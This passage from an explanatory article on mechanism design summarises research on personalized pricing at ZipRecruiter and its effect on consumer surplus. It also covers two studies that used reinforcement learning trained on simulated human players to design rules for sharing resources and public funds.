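The effect of personalized pricing on consumers depends on the single price it is compared with. Dubé and Misra used their model to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what the service is worth to customers and what they pay. Compared with a single price of $327, uncapped personalized prices reduced total surplus by 25%, even though 63% of customers would have paid less. With the cap, the loss was 2%. But ZipRecruiter charged $249, and the loss compared with that price was 11%. No customer in the September sample would have paid less than the original $99.

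Smaller firms were more likely to gain from personalization, while firms that offered more employee benefits tended to pay more. Dubé and Misra also calculated the effect of a privacy law that barred the company from using some of the answers. In some cases, the restriction reduced total consumer surplus further, because the groups the company could form from the remaining information were worse for customers.

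Buyers had little opportunity to manipulate these prices. They saw a price only after registering, and a firm that misdescribed itself would have received less suitable candidates. Dubé and Misra caution that the results may not hold in markets where buyers can manipulate prices. They also did not study competition from other sellers or a long-term backlash against unequal prices.

### Mechanisms learned from simulated people

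In a laboratory, researchers can test new rules that a company might not risk with its customers. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a repeated game in which a mechanism divides a shared resource among several players. Each player can return resources to the pool with interest or keep them. The mechanism may exhaust the pool if it is too generous to players who keep everything, but if it gives out too little, players have little to return.

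Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the mechanism that gave the simulated players the highest total return. The study's 2024 preprint reports that people earned more under this mechanism than under the two kinds of rule used for comparison. The learned mechanism was more generous when the pool was fuller, and temporarily gave less to players who failed to contribute. The researchers used these patterns to write a simpler rule that they could explain to players. This rule worked about as well as the learned mechanism and was more popular.

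*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) took a similar approach. Researchers trained a mechanism to divide public funds in a way that would win simulated players' votes. They then had new human players vote between it and rival mechanisms, added the results to their model of behaviour, and repeated the process.

Both studies test whether a model fitted to behaviour under some rules can predict behaviour well enough to design other rules. The Markov-chain approach to advertising auctions assumes that it can. The success with human players supports this assumption for these games. But a designer who kept retraining the mechanism on the same people would also have to consider whether they were changing their behaviour to influence it.
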